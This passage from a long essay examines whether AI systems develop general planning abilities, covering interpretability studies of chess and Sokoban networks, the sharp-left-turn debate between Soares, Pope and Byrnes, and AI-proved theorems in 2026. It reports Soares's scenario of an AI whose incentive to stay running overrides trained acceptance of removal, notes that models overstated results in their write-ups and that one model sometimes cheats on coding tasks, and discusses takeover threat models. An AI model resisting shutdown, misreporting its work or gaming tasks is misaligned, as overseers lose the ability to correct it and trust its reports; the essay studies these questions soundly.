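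On artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, the network still moved legally 90% of the time, but it found Stockfish's best move only 2% of the time. It had learned how the pieces move well enough to apply the rules almost anywhere, but its ability to choose good moves depended much more on familiar positions. Pope's account predicts this better than Shapira's, because a search that had the rules and the goal should have found good moves on the strange boards too. However, nobody had shown that this particular network looks ahead at all, which weakens the comparison.

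Language models handle far more kinds of problems than game networks do, so they are a more natural place to look for a single planner that serves many tasks. *What's the plan?* reports signs of planning in both question answering and poetry, but these don't establish that the same mechanism is at work in both. Choosing a word a line in advance is also very different from predicting an action's effects in the world.

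### Redirecting a learned search

Wentworth thinks a general search inside an AI could be good news. If tools for examining networks were good enough, he argues, developers could retarget the search and skip the more complicated safety schemes. According to *the pointer resolution problem*, an essay that criticises the idea, developers would first find the AI's internal concept of what they want it to aim for, such as the user's intentions. They would then find the search process and rewire it to aim at that concept.

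This assumes that the AI has such a concept, that the concept is precise enough to use, that people can identify it reliably, and that the system contains a search whose goal they can replace. *The pointer resolution problem* accepts that the concept might exist but warns that it could be very fuzzy. A vague idea of what users want may be good enough for predicting what they will write, but a search aimed at it could exploit the vagueness.

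The experiments so far bear mostly on the last assumption. Replacing one rhyme with another comes closest to what Wentworth has in mind, and it works, but one rhyme is much the same kind of goal as another. The Sokoban network also accepts new goals in a narrow sense, because the targets are in different places in each level. Nobody in these studies got it to pursue a different kind of goal, such as keeping boxes away from the targets. Its plan can also be changed without changing its goal. When Taufeeque's team forced a worse plan on it and then stopped interfering, it usually worked out a better plan and followed that. The network has no stored preference for short routes that developers could edit to make it prefer long ones.

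A programmed chess search isn't automatically flexible. Mészáros and colleagues point out that ordinary Stockfish can't play Horde, a variant in which Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces, so they had to use a version built for variants. A learned network is harder to redirect to a new goal, since its habits are suited to winning. One participant in the discussion of Wentworth's idea gave the example of a player who wants as many pawns as possible at some point in the game. Shortcuts for judging who will win wouldn't help that player much, and learning new ones could take separate training.

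Another critic argued that a system might really compare ten plans, or a million, while most of the work goes into deciding which plans to propose. If a parcel planner habitually proposes only trucks, giving its search a new goal will change only which truck it sends. If the search generates its own shortcuts and subgoals, as Wentworth expects, a new goal would lead to new proposals. The game networks give Wentworth's view little support, but his claim is about much more capable systems.

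The same critic doubted that anyone could easily redirect an adult's search, even with full access to edit their brain, and preferred safety methods that don't depend on finding a search. Such methods can also use weaker tools. For example, a tool that can only detect when a model's reasoning involves making a pathogen would provide a useful warning, but it wouldn't be enough to retarget a search.

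### What looking inside can miss

Even a correctly identified planner may not determine what a network does. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) also studied Leela, recording the move it would have chosen if it had stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an earlier layer had the correct move but the final output did not. Nearly half of these puzzles ended in checkmate. Jenner's tests gave similar results on these puzzles, so the look-ahead was working. The correct move usually involved a sacrifice, and later layers usually replaced it with a quiet, safe move.

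Sandmann and colleagues then adjusted the network's activity to make it respond less to the opponent's threats, and it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had been getting wrong. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same adjustment led it to solve 519 that it had previously failed and fail 129 that it had previously solved. The tree search that Leela was trained to match would have put 93% of its weight on the correct moves, so the training did not cause the original errors. The network contains both something like Shapira's neat reasoning and the learned habits that Pope expected, and the habits override the reasoning in the positions it gets wrong.

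Failing to find a planner is weak evidence too. The Sokoban network has only 1.29 million parameters, yet the team that knew it best at first concluded that it probably didn't compare plans. Even their later, more detailed study left 21 of the network's 96 channels unexplained. Frontier language models are many thousands of times larger, and a complete account of one is much further off. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that Anthropic's 2025 explanations of Claude's behaviour hold only for the prompts the researchers examined, so finding a plan behind one couplet doesn't show how the model handles other tasks.

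## What human history shows about abilities beyond training

The networks in those experiments planned in games and couplets similar to those they had trained on. Shapira cites humans as his main evidence that planning can reach far beyond training. In the debate, he asked Pope to imagine that they were surveying the Earth a million years ago. Fish are "trained" on swimming and beavers on building dams, so an observer going by this evidence would laugh at the idea that some species would one day go to the moon, which doesn't even have air.

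Beavers got better at building dams over many generations because natural selection favoured good dam builders. It never favoured humans for being good at building rockets. People "reasoned into outer space", Shapira said, and then relied on their wits. He concluded that evolution had produced a general goal-to-action mapper by accident, and that AI developers might be about to do the same.

He is right that human abilities go far beyond anything selection favoured directly, but it doesn't follow that each human brain contains a general mapper. People 50,000 years ago had much the same brains, yet they could not have reached the moon however much they planned. The people who did get there drew on centuries of physics, metallurgy and mathematics. Chimpanzees could not have used that knowledge, so the brain matters too. The moon landing doesn't show how much of the achievement came from the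 brain and how much from accumulated knowledge.

### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares uses the same example to forecast a "sharp left turn". He expects that some team will eventually get an AI that generalises far enough to master physics, bioengineering and psychology, and to threaten the whole world more or less alone. The AI probably wouldn't need training in its most impressive feats, just as humans reached the moon without many generations of selection for rocket engineering.

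Soares expects the AI's alignment to fail at the same moment. Natural selection gave our ancestors hunger and sexual desire, which led them to spread their genes. When their descendants became able to reason about genetic fitness, they did not adopt it as their goal, and they invented condoms, which let them have sex without reproducing.

Soares explains the difference by arguing that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, so they all pull a system towards the same abilities. He calls this an "attractor well", and it offers a reason for Shapira's basin of attraction. But those abilities can serve almost any goal, and Soares sees no equally strong pull towards the goals that developers want. In his example, a company trains an AI to let its operators remove it from various video games. The training seems to work, but once the AI is much more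 capable, its incentive to stay in operation outweighs the habit. An AI would not have to rewrite itself for this to happen, since humans became far more capable than other animals without understanding their own minds.

Soares mentions the objection that culture alone might explain the human lead, and that no AI developed within human culture could gain a similar lead. He chooses not to argue the point.

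### Pope's reply

Pope told Shapira that he wouldn't have made the observer's mistake, because he forecasts by trying to work out what causes brains and AI systems to learn as they do, rather than by extrapolating from past observations. A million years ago, he said, he would have noticed a "huge inefficiency". Beavers learn throughout their lives, but most of what they learn disappears when they die. A species that could keep that knowledge should progress much faster than evolution alone would allow.

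Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, puts rough numbers on this. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a generation of 20 years, during which evolution makes one. If only one ten-thousandth of what people learn passes into culture, the ratio is still

$$\frac{1.2 \times 10^9}{10^4} \approx 10^5,$$

so culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as evolution. This counts one update in a brain as equal to one generation of selection, although Pope thinks the brain's updates are probably worth more. The result also depends on how much knowledge survives. If it were one part in a billion, culture would hardly be faster than evolution at all. On this account, better transmission could cause an enormous jump even if individual brains became no better at planning.

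Pope argues that AI training has no comparable waste to remove. Developers use most of their computation on one large training run, rather than putting a model through billions of steps of learning, deleting it, and then making one small change to the design of the next. They start each new model from scratch, but each uses far more computation than the one before. If the increase is tenfold each time, all the earlier models together used only about 11% as much as the newest, so recovering that computation would add little.

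He concludes that if people understand what caused the human jump, and that cause is absent from AI development, they should stop citing evolution in forecasts about AI, even as an illustration. He compares citing it to estimating the risk of car fires from a company whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Other manufacturers may have to worry about fires, but this company's explosions don't show how likely those fires are.

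Pope also rejects Soares's condom example. Each person learns values from their own surroundings, rather than learning them on the prehistoric savannah and carrying them into a city. Ancient and modern humans are therefore more like two training runs on different data than like one system used outside its training distribution. This weakens the comparison with an AI that has stopped learning and meets new situations. The objection has less force for an AI that keeps learning during use, because such an AI also gets new data that its designers didn't choose.

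None of this rules out rapid progress, which Pope says could happen in two ways. AIs could contribute to AI research, or they could seek out new training data, for example by running a fast cycle of biological experiments. He expects either to be less abrupt than the human jump and easier to study beforehand. He considers the second riskier because repeated training on data that AIs had chosen or written could gradually move their values away from human ones.

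### How well does anyone understand the human jump?

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, objects in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that explaining one development in human history is no reason to stop citing evolution altogether. He says Pope's standard would rule out most arguments from past cases if it were applied generally. A reply to Mowshowitz defends the space clowns example as a case of two situations that look alike but have entirely different causes, so that one is no evidence about the other.

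That defence works if Pope has identified the right cause, but there is some reason to doubt this. Death doesn't erase everything that other animals learn, because many young animals imitate their parents. If passing on more knowledge had always been so valuable, we would expect other species to do much more of it. Perhaps something else changed first, such as language, the use of fire or closer cooperation, and made more knowledge worth passing on. Unless we know what that change was, it is hard to be sure that nothing similar will happen in AI development.

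AI is also wasteful in a way similar to the beavers. When a language model works something out for a user, its parameters normally stay the same, so the next conversation starts without the result unless somebody saves it. Pope's comparison covers the computation spent on training, so it leaves out this loss. The loss has grown since 2023, because models now reason at length before they answer.

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, but in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025) he argues that Pope explains only part of human progress. He says progress requires people to generate and pass on ideas, select the good ones, and keep building on them. He accepts that language models will not get a sudden boost from learning to absorb ideas, because they already absorb enormous quantities of them. But he thought in early 2025 that they did not yet select good ideas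 and keep building on them, because what they rejected or improved in one conversation did not change their permanent knowledge.

Byrnes gives the example of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them new data. An AI can do something similar by searching for proofs and learning from the ones that pass a proof checker. But people built mathematics without proof checkers, by judging whether ideas were plausible and fitted together. Byrnes calls this discernment and notes that it also works, less reliably, in law or business, where no program can check the answer. Pope had said that a system can teach itself if it is better at recognising good work than at producing it. Byrnes adds that human discernment improves with practice.

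Byrnes replaces the evolution analogy with a story about Ev, a demigod who designs the human brain 100,000 years ago. She gives it a learning method and some drives, such as a liking for sweet food, so that people will spread their genes. She tests the design in prehistoric Africa, leaves, and comes back today to find ice cream, video games and birth control. Ev couldn't have tested for these options because people created them after she left, and Byrnes thinks AI programmers could be surprised in a similar way. He expects Ev would be even more surprised if she left for another 100,000 years, so the problem isn't confined to a single jump when culture began.

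Some writers answer that Ev should be fairly pleased, since people still have children and have not died out. More importantly, developers can supervise their AIs, whereas Ev never checked on her creations. Byrnes accepts this, but doubts that people could keep up with AIs that kept inventing new things.

### The sealed box

In the comments on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes proposes a test of whether language models could make the kind of progress that people made, without an outside teacher, between 30,000 BC and today. Millions of models would run in a sealed box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Byrnes thinks such progress is impossible for current language models.

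His reasons, which he also gave other readers, are that notes outside the network can't hold a whole new science and that models trained on their own conclusions build on their mistakes. So something in the box has to decide which ideas to keep.

Mistakes can pile up dangerously when new ideas depend on earlier ones. Suppose each new idea depends on 30 earlier ones. If 10% of accepted ideas are wrong, and the mistakes are independent, only 4% of new ideas rest entirely on sound ones, compared with 74% if 1% are wrong.

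One reader wondered whether intelligent adults who could remember only the past hour might still invent almost anything by taking obsessive notes. In reply, Byrnes imagined people from a century before anyone had developed linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices, each working for an hour and leaving notes for the next. He thinks they would fail to invent it, however many people took part, because nobody can absorb a large set of unfamiliar concepts in an hour, let alone extend it.

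Byrnes's example is convincing at first, but human scientists also depend on what others have written down. Each one starts out knowing nothing, spends decades learning from other people's notes, and has limited time to add to them. A model could likewise contribute something if it had enough working memory left after absorbing the notes. Models may gradually get better at this as they handle longer material, so the example doesn't show that the limit is permanent.

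Prehistoric people could experiment on real plants, metals and diseases, while the models in the box could discover only what the programmers' virtual world contained. They might fail because that world was too simple. Success would not refute Pope's view that abilities follow data, because the models' experiments would produce new data, but it would show that a system could find its own data and use them well without human help.

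Failing to go beyond their training wouldn't make the models harmless either. In their 2026 interview, Shapira told Byrnes that novelty no longer seemed much of a barrier, since an AI might be able to destroy the world with known methods. Byrnes said he didn't think language models could wipe out humanity and then run the world by themselves, but he encouraged others to work on the models' risks.

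### Does accumulation need a planner?

Byrnes thinks that whatever selects ideas in the box would have to be grounded in consequentialism, one of his two sources of ability, and that this would eventually make the AIs ruthless. Evolution is a counterexample to part of this. A commenter on his post noted that natural selection also learns from consequences, at a few bits per lifetime. It has gradually produced eyes and wings without forecasting anything. Culture could sometimes work the same way. If people in a fishing village copy whoever catches the most fish, their nets can improve for centuries without anyone understanding why.

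So accumulation needs selection, which can happen without a planner, but only when people can make many trials and each failure wastes little time and material. A village can try hundreds of bad nets, but nobody could develop a moon rocket by launching millions of random designs. Byrnes makes a similar point about science, where some researchers make far more lasting progress than others from the same amount of measurement. Somebody has to judge which ideas are worth testing and which experiments would test them, and choosing an experiment for what it will reveal is a form of planning.

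This kind of planning can have a narrow aim. The system that predicts the tides, for example, has to choose its observations but has no reason to change the sea. The risk grows if a system also selects its own methods by how much they achieve, because gaining money, computers or influence would then count as an improvement. Human institutions select for both accuracy and success, which may be why history can't settle the question.

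People are also planners, and most of them are not ruthless. One commenter suggested that this is partly because of how people learn. They set subgoals that fit their values, get better at achieving them, and often notice when achieving one has harmed something else they care about. Byrnes agrees that, given the human example, a safe design probably exists, but he adds that it might require growing up with a human body in a human community, which developers could hardly reproduce.

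If culture explains most of the jump in human abilities, the moon landing is weaker evidence for the single powerful algorithm Shapira has in mind. A jump in AI could still come from a better way of keeping and sharing what systems learn. A child takes about twenty years to learn enough of a science to add to it, while a copy of an AI starts with everything the original had learned. Byrnes says that anyone who could build one AI with the abilities of the mathematician John von Neumann could almost certainly run a million of them, all sharing their knowledge directly. But they would also share their blind spots, so they would probably be worse than a million different people at catching one another's mistakes.

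## How far AI abilities reach beyond their training data

A million copies of one AI could share everything they know without adding to it. Whether they can add to it depends on how far a learned system can go beyond its training data, and people use "beyond its training data" to describe different achievements. A system may reach a new answer by known methods, as a calculator does when it multiplies two numbers nobody has multiplied before. It may invent a method, as Newton and Leibniz did with calculus. Or it may become competent in a field with no examples to learn from, which is roughly what Pope thought copying a strawberry cell by cell would take.

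New answers alone do little to support Shapira's case, because calculators also produce them and nobody considers calculators dangerous. New methods would support it much more, and competence without any training examples would directly contradict Pope.

### Einstein and the 1911 test

In the 2023 debate, Shapira described special relativity as reasoning from a few constraints, and Pope thought that Einstein had needed a lot of data to know which constraints to choose. The theory itself suggests that both had a point. It assumes that the laws of physics are the same for everyone in steady motion, and that the speed of light, $c$, is too. Imagine a clock that ticks each time a flash of light has gone up to a mirror at height $L$ and back. For someone travelling with the clock, a tick takes $2L/c$. Someone who sees the clock pass at speed $v$ sees the light follow two diagonals, so by Pythagoras's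 theorem the tick takes a time $t$ with

$$\left(\frac{ct}{2}\right)^2 = L^2 + \left(\frac{vt}{2}\right)^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad t = \frac{2L/c}{\sqrt{1-v^2/c^2}}.$$

Each tick of a clock moving at 60% of the speed of light takes 1.25 times as long. A schoolchild can follow the short deduction, but the assumption about light is the hard part, and the reasons for taking it seriously came from decades of work on electricity, magnetism and optics.

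Pope told Shapira that Einstein was about the most impressive example either of them could easily name of someone generalising beyond their data, and that most economically valuable intellectual work needs far less of this. He also agreed that an AI could clearly generalise better than Einstein. So even on Pope's view, AI might be able to do most of the work that people are paid for, despite the limits of generalisation.

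Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a version of the Einstein test for machines. Developers would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. Much of the material already existed. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces, and Einstein had argued that a person in a small closed box can't tell gravity from acceleration. Astronomers knew that Mercury's closest point to the sun shifts by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory could explain (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). General relativity predicts an extra shift per orbit of

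$$\Delta\varphi = \frac{6\pi G M}{a(1-e^2)c^2},$$

where $G$ is the gravitational constant, $M$ is the sun's mass, $a$ is half the length of the orbit and $e$ measures how stretched the orbit is. For Mercury this comes to about 0.1035 arcseconds, and 415 orbits a century make 43. The unfinished theory that Einstein had in 1913 gave only 18.

A model trained only on text from before 1911 could therefore test its theories against a known number, without anybody telling it the correct theory. If it succeeded, Pope could still point out that the ingredients were in its data, but he would find it harder to argue that reasoning can't take a system far from them. A failure would be hard to interpret, because the text that survives from before 1911 is a tiny fraction of what current models learn from, and the model might reason badly about everything. Developers would also have to keep later physics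 out of every stage of training, including any practice problems written by people who already know the theory.

### Ciphers and four-letter strings

Researchers have more control over simpler tests. McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, asked GPT-4 to decode messages in which every letter had moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The rule doesn't depend on what the message says, so a system that simply applied it would do equally well on every message. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages when the answer was a likely sequence of words, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one.

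A slight bias towards familiar text can produce a gap this large. If a message has twenty letters and mistakes are independent, decoding 51% of messages correctly requires getting 96.7% of the letters right, and decoding 13% requires getting 90.3% right. In a 2024 follow-up, McCoy and colleagues found that o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, decoded 92% of the likeliest messages and 47% of the least likely. Reasoning made the model much better at applying the rule, but it still did better when the answer was familiar.

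Nobody outside the companies knows exactly what data these models were trained on. Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, avoided this problem by training very small models from scratch on strings of four letters. The models learned to write out the steps of two operations, one that moved each letter along the alphabet and one that rotated the string. They got essentially every answer right on combinations of operations from the training data, but only about one in 10,000 right on a combination that was missing from it. They also failed on strings with a different number of letters, although a little further training on the new cases fixed the problem.

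This is strong evidence that written reasoning can be an imitation of familiar steps, but much weaker evidence about how far large models can go beyond their training data. Zhao's models had almost no chance to learn how to combine things in general, while a model that has seen thousands of kinds of combination has some chance.

Bad test conditions can also make a model seem unable to generalise. ARC is a family of tests built from unfamiliar puzzles, and its newer version requires a system to find out how a small game works by playing it. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official software, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and eventually dropped older actions. When the testers kept the reasoning and summarised old material, the same model scored 38.3% and wrote a sixth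 as much text. The deletions therefore explained part of the low score, but the model was still far from a full score without them.

### How AI proved theorems in 2026

*The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (Quanta Magazine, April 2026) said that no single AI result was "a world-beating breakthrough". The next month, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought that no arrangement could do much better than a well-chosen grid. The model found one that does, using ideas from what Quanta Magazine called a distant branch of mathematics. People improved on its result within weeks.

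In August, Anthropic published a result about the distribution of prime numbers. Its staff had asked Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and Anthropic described the result as an unintended by-product of Claude's failed attempt. The result built on earlier ideas by human mathematicians.

OpenAI's September proof took far more work. It settled a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and carries a million-dollar prize. *Revisiting my master's thesis with AI* (Shepherd, 2026) summarises the company's description of the process. Groups of agents tried different variants of the problem, and OpenAI fed an intermediate result back into the search. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once and reached a proposed solution after 88 hours, which is about a century of continuous work for one agent if they all worked throughout. Writing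 the proof in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step, took another 17 hours.

The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster has asked whether OpenAI's work drew on private sessions in which he and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic mathematician, used OpenAI's programming agent Codex. If it did, some of what looked like generalisation came from unpublished human research.

OpenAI then gave a model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and in October released manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 of them, about 9%. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus had similar or lower rates, succeeding on 9 of 353 Erdős problems and 44 of 492 conjectures about sequences of whole numbers. According to Martin Cid Magazine, its successes were mostly in areas where people had already written a lot of mathematics in Lean. Pope would expect this, but a large Lean library also makes proofs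 easier to check, so the pattern doesn't separate the effect of data from the effect of checking.

The same month, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. It implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. The Kakeya conjecture is about how little room is needed to turn a needle, and people had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

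The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, whose zeros control how irregularly the primes are spread. It says that all the zeros that matter lie on a single line. If every such zero is within a distance $\delta$ of the line, the error in the standard estimate of the number of primes up to $n$ is at most about

$$n^{1/2+\delta}.$$

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that by October an AI had proved that $\delta$ is at most 3/8. For $n = 10^{24}$, this allows an error of about $10^{21}$. The Riemann hypothesis implies that $\delta$ is zero, which cuts the error to about $10^{12}$. Aaronson says the 3/8 bound already had most of the consequences for number theory that a full proof of the hypothesis would have.

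Alpöge announced the full proof, which he found with Claude, on 20 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes his description of how they did it. The argument descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov used for a simpler version of the hypothesis, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. To bound the number $N$ of solutions to an equation, Stepanov's method builds a polynomial of degree $d$ that has a zero of multiplicity $M$ at every solution. A polynomial of degree $d$ has at most $d$ zeros, counted with multiplicity, so

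$$N \le \frac{d}{M}.$$

If a polynomial has degree 1,000 and multiplicity 10 at each solution, there can be at most 100 solutions. For polynomials, differentiation produces the multiplicity, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. Claude replaced differentiation with a long chain of theta lifts, an existing construction that turns functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. Each link stands in for some of the multiplicity, and for a sum over numbers up to $X$, Claude proposed about $\sqrt{X}$ links, or a million when $X$ is a trillion.

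Alpöge had chosen the direction. He was trying to combine two ideas that had worked together in a toy problem, and he guided Claude to the right setting for them. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." The steps came quickly, and some were by other AI systems. His timeline runs 41 days, from an OpenAI announcement on 6 October about one of Stepanov's tools to the proof.

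Three days after the announcement, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a question that had been open since the late 1970s. It compares two quantities computed from a square grid of numbers:

$$\det A = \sum_\sigma \mathrm{sgn}(\sigma)\prod_i a_{i\sigma(i)}, \qquad \mathrm{perm}\, A = \sum_\sigma \prod_i a_{i\sigma(i)}.$$

Both sums run over every way $\sigma$ of picking one entry from each row and column, which for a 20-by-20 grid means about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ terms. The plus and minus signs in the determinant make so much cancel that a computer can calculate it in only a few thousand steps. According to the theorem, the permanent has no comparable shortcut. An AI could disprove Erdős's conjecture by finding an arrangement of points, but to prove this theorem it had to rule out every possible shortcut, including ones nobody has thought of.

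### Were the ideas new?

Some AI proofs have been judged more original than others. A 2026 AI proof settled an old question by showing that at most eight sets of loops can cover any network of a certain kind exactly twice. Scientific American found surprisingly few new ideas in it. The AI had combined methods that people had already tried and got slightly further with them. James Maynard of Oxford, however, told the magazine that the problem behind Anthropic's August result had needed "a new real idea, which this new result seems to provide".

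Experts assessed the unit distance result differently. In The Decoder, a technology news site, the number theorist Arul Shankar said it showed that models can have "original ingenious ideas". Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, thought the proof offered nothing fundamentally new about geometry. Both can be right, because the originality lay in applying number theory to a problem where few people had expected it to help. Pope could call this interpolating across known reasoning, but if joining two distant fields counts as interpolation, so does much of the best human mathematics.

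The Riemann hypothesis is a fairer test because the mathematician Terence Tao said in March 2026, before the proof, that proving it would probably take a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected before. Alpöge says the proof makes such a connection, between Stepanov's method and the theory of theta lifts. But this is one participant's description of a 17-million-line proof. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, judges that the proof is too long and rough for anyone to say yet whether it contains ideas that will be useful elsewhere.

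Several independent checkers confirmed the proof within a day, so its correctness isn't in question. Its meaning is. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, quoted by McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objects that nobody can reasonably claim to understand the document, and De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a real proof has to give people insight. This would be a good reason to want a better proof. It isn't a reason to doubt that the system reached an answer that no person had reached. (Alessandro Maria Masullo, working without AI, has a draft of more than 900 pages that may also lead to a proof, though Masullo says that it still has many problems.)

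The proof also bears on Pope's hope that people will be able to read the feedback that AI systems learn from. Anyone can read a proof checker's verdict of "valid" or "invalid", even though nobody has read the proof itself. This is harmless in mathematics, because a valid proof can't have side effects, but a "valid" verdict on a DNA sequence would be much less reassuring.

People had expected this to take much longer. A week before the announcement, forecasters expected a proof around 2035, and in July they had expected it in the 2040s. Tao had speculated about 2050. When asked for the chance of a proof within 40 days, Claude answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". The result doesn't refute Pope, who had made no forecast about mathematics, but it shows that confident judgements about how far reasoning can go beyond the data have been unreliable, even when experts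 made them.

### Inventing methods for AI research

AI research also needs new ideas, and models have been much less impressive at producing them. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested whether models could invent a training method as good as self-distillation policy optimisation, which people had recently invented and the models had never seen. This method lets an AI teach itself from its earlier mistakes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the best attempt, by GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after experiments that cost thousands of dollars in computing time. Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated their results.

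Newer models did better, but their training data already included the human method. A test like this therefore soon stops being useful. Each time the models improve, the testers need another human invention too recent to be in the new models' training data.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars of computing for each question. The agents did all of the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions themselves. The original authors graded the results and rejected both of the agents' papers. A second model with different supporting software failed in the same way.

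Both studies compare AI with human work that had already turned out well. Epoch chose a method that people published because it worked, and Kirgis and colleagues chose high-quality papers. Most human ideas for training methods fail too, and few researchers could produce a good paper in six days on a question they had just received. The comparisons show that the models, on a short deadline, couldn't match good human research. Testing whether they are worse than a typical researcher would require giving people the same questions, money and time.

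Outside these tests, AI already speeds up AI research considerably. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, investigated this effect at Anthropic. According to its report, as summarised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI itself probably accounted for most of the speedup. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold that its safety policy calls dramatic acceleration.

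These findings fit with the rejected papers if most progress comes from many small improvements that researchers can measure. According to The Decoder, Anthropic said in June that Claude could handle the incremental work between major changes of approach, and that people made only a single-digit percentage of decisions about direction. Those few decisions may matter a great deal, since a bad idea at the start can waste all the engineering that follows. But a system can speed up progress within the current paradigm without inventing the next one.

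### Pope's forecast for 2028

Pope's forecast of expert programming in every language, but probably no copied strawberry, runs until October 2028.

The programming forecast looks close to correct, with almost two years left. In June 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol set a record on Terminal-Bench, which tests real work on a computer's command line. But Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, notes that the model sometimes cheats, according to OpenAI's own documentation. The agents in Kirgis's study needed no help with their code.

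The Riemann proof is evidence about the "every language" part of Pope's forecast. Pope was optimistic because there is plenty of code to learn from, but Lean is a specialised language, and Williams thinks the 17 million lines are probably more Lean than people have ever written. An AI can hardly have written them by imitating a large stock of human examples. It had a program that immediately checked whether each line was right. Pope's forecast was good, but his explanation needs at least to include this kind of feedback.

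No one has announced copying a strawberry, so that part of the forecast has also held so far. But the prediction was cautious, and more than one explanation fits it. Pope attributed the difficulty to a lack of data and theory. Someone who thinks feedback matters more would point out that each attempt to grow a particular arrangement of cells takes weeks in a laboratory, and that comparing the result with the original might destroy both.

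### Novelty or the cost of checking?

AI's results in 2026 were not consistently best on familiar work and worst on problems that need new methods, which is the pattern we would expect if novelty set the limit.

| Task | New method needed? | How people or programs check it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | seldom | tests that run in seconds or minutes | close to Pope's forecast |
| Riemann hypothesis | probably | a proof checker | proved |
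| A better training method | yes | costly experiments | at most 15% of the human gain |
| Everyday tasks at Epoch | seldom | human graders | no task up to the usual standard |
| Unpublished research questions | yes | the original authors | both papers rejected |

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models on everyday tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, by the standards that Epoch applies to its staff. Although the internet is full of examples of such work, the leading models averaged only 65% of the marks in October. A newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, reached about 82% in November, but no model met Epoch's standard on any task. Having many examples to learn from didn't make the models as good at this work as they were at mathematics.

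How easily answers can be checked explains more of the pattern. A language model can try a step in a proof, get immediate feedback on whether it works, and try again, both in training and in use. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks mostly cover tasks that are easy to grade, which makes AI look better on tests than it is at most jobs. Yudkowsky made the same distinction after the Riemann proof but did not find it reassuring. He thought the methods should generalise to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", and that this includes making AI better at making AI.

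The training-method experiment complicates this, since an agent could test each method by running it and measuring the gain. But each test cost money and time. Suppose an agent has $5,000 and each experiment costs $50. It can compare 100 methods, and picking the best of them provides at most about 6.6 bits of optimisation. A system that can check ten million candidates for a step in a proof gets up to about 23 bits. It can also see which line of a failed proof was wrong and keep the lemmas that were right. After a disappointing training run, an agent may learn only that something about the method, the settings or the data didn't work.

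The boundary seems to depend on how much a system can learn from each attempt and how many attempts it can make. The comparison is imperfect, though. The systems behind the most famous proofs were among the strongest in existence, with expert help on the Riemann hypothesis, while Epoch tested publicly available models. Companies have also trained systems heavily on mathematics and code because those are easy to check, so these fields have more practice data as well as better feedback.

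Pope could accept most of this. He had always said that a system needs data that separate competent actions from incompetent ones, and a proof checker produces such data without limit. He didn't expect that this could take a system so far from anything people had done. Shapira's worst scenarios still involve attempts that are slow, expensive and hard to repeat, such as designing an organism or defeating determined opponents. Williams suggests that models that solve the hardest problems in mathematics might still struggle to plan a wedding.

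A good simulator could move that boundary. If a program could predict how a strawberry cell grows as reliably as Lean checks a proof, a system could make millions of attempts before anyone ran a laboratory experiment. But the simulator would have to be very accurate, or the search would favor attempts that succeed only because of the simulator's errors.

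## How consistently current AI agents pursue goals

A system that can find a good plan may not do so on every task, and it may stray from the plan partway through. Shapira's definition of a mapper covers only the ability to return effective actions. His takeover scenarios also need an AI that keeps working towards its goal through a long series of obstacles, and researchers have started to measure this persistence separately.

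### Do models use the abilities they have?

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use its resources and abilities to achieve a given goal. They measure it as

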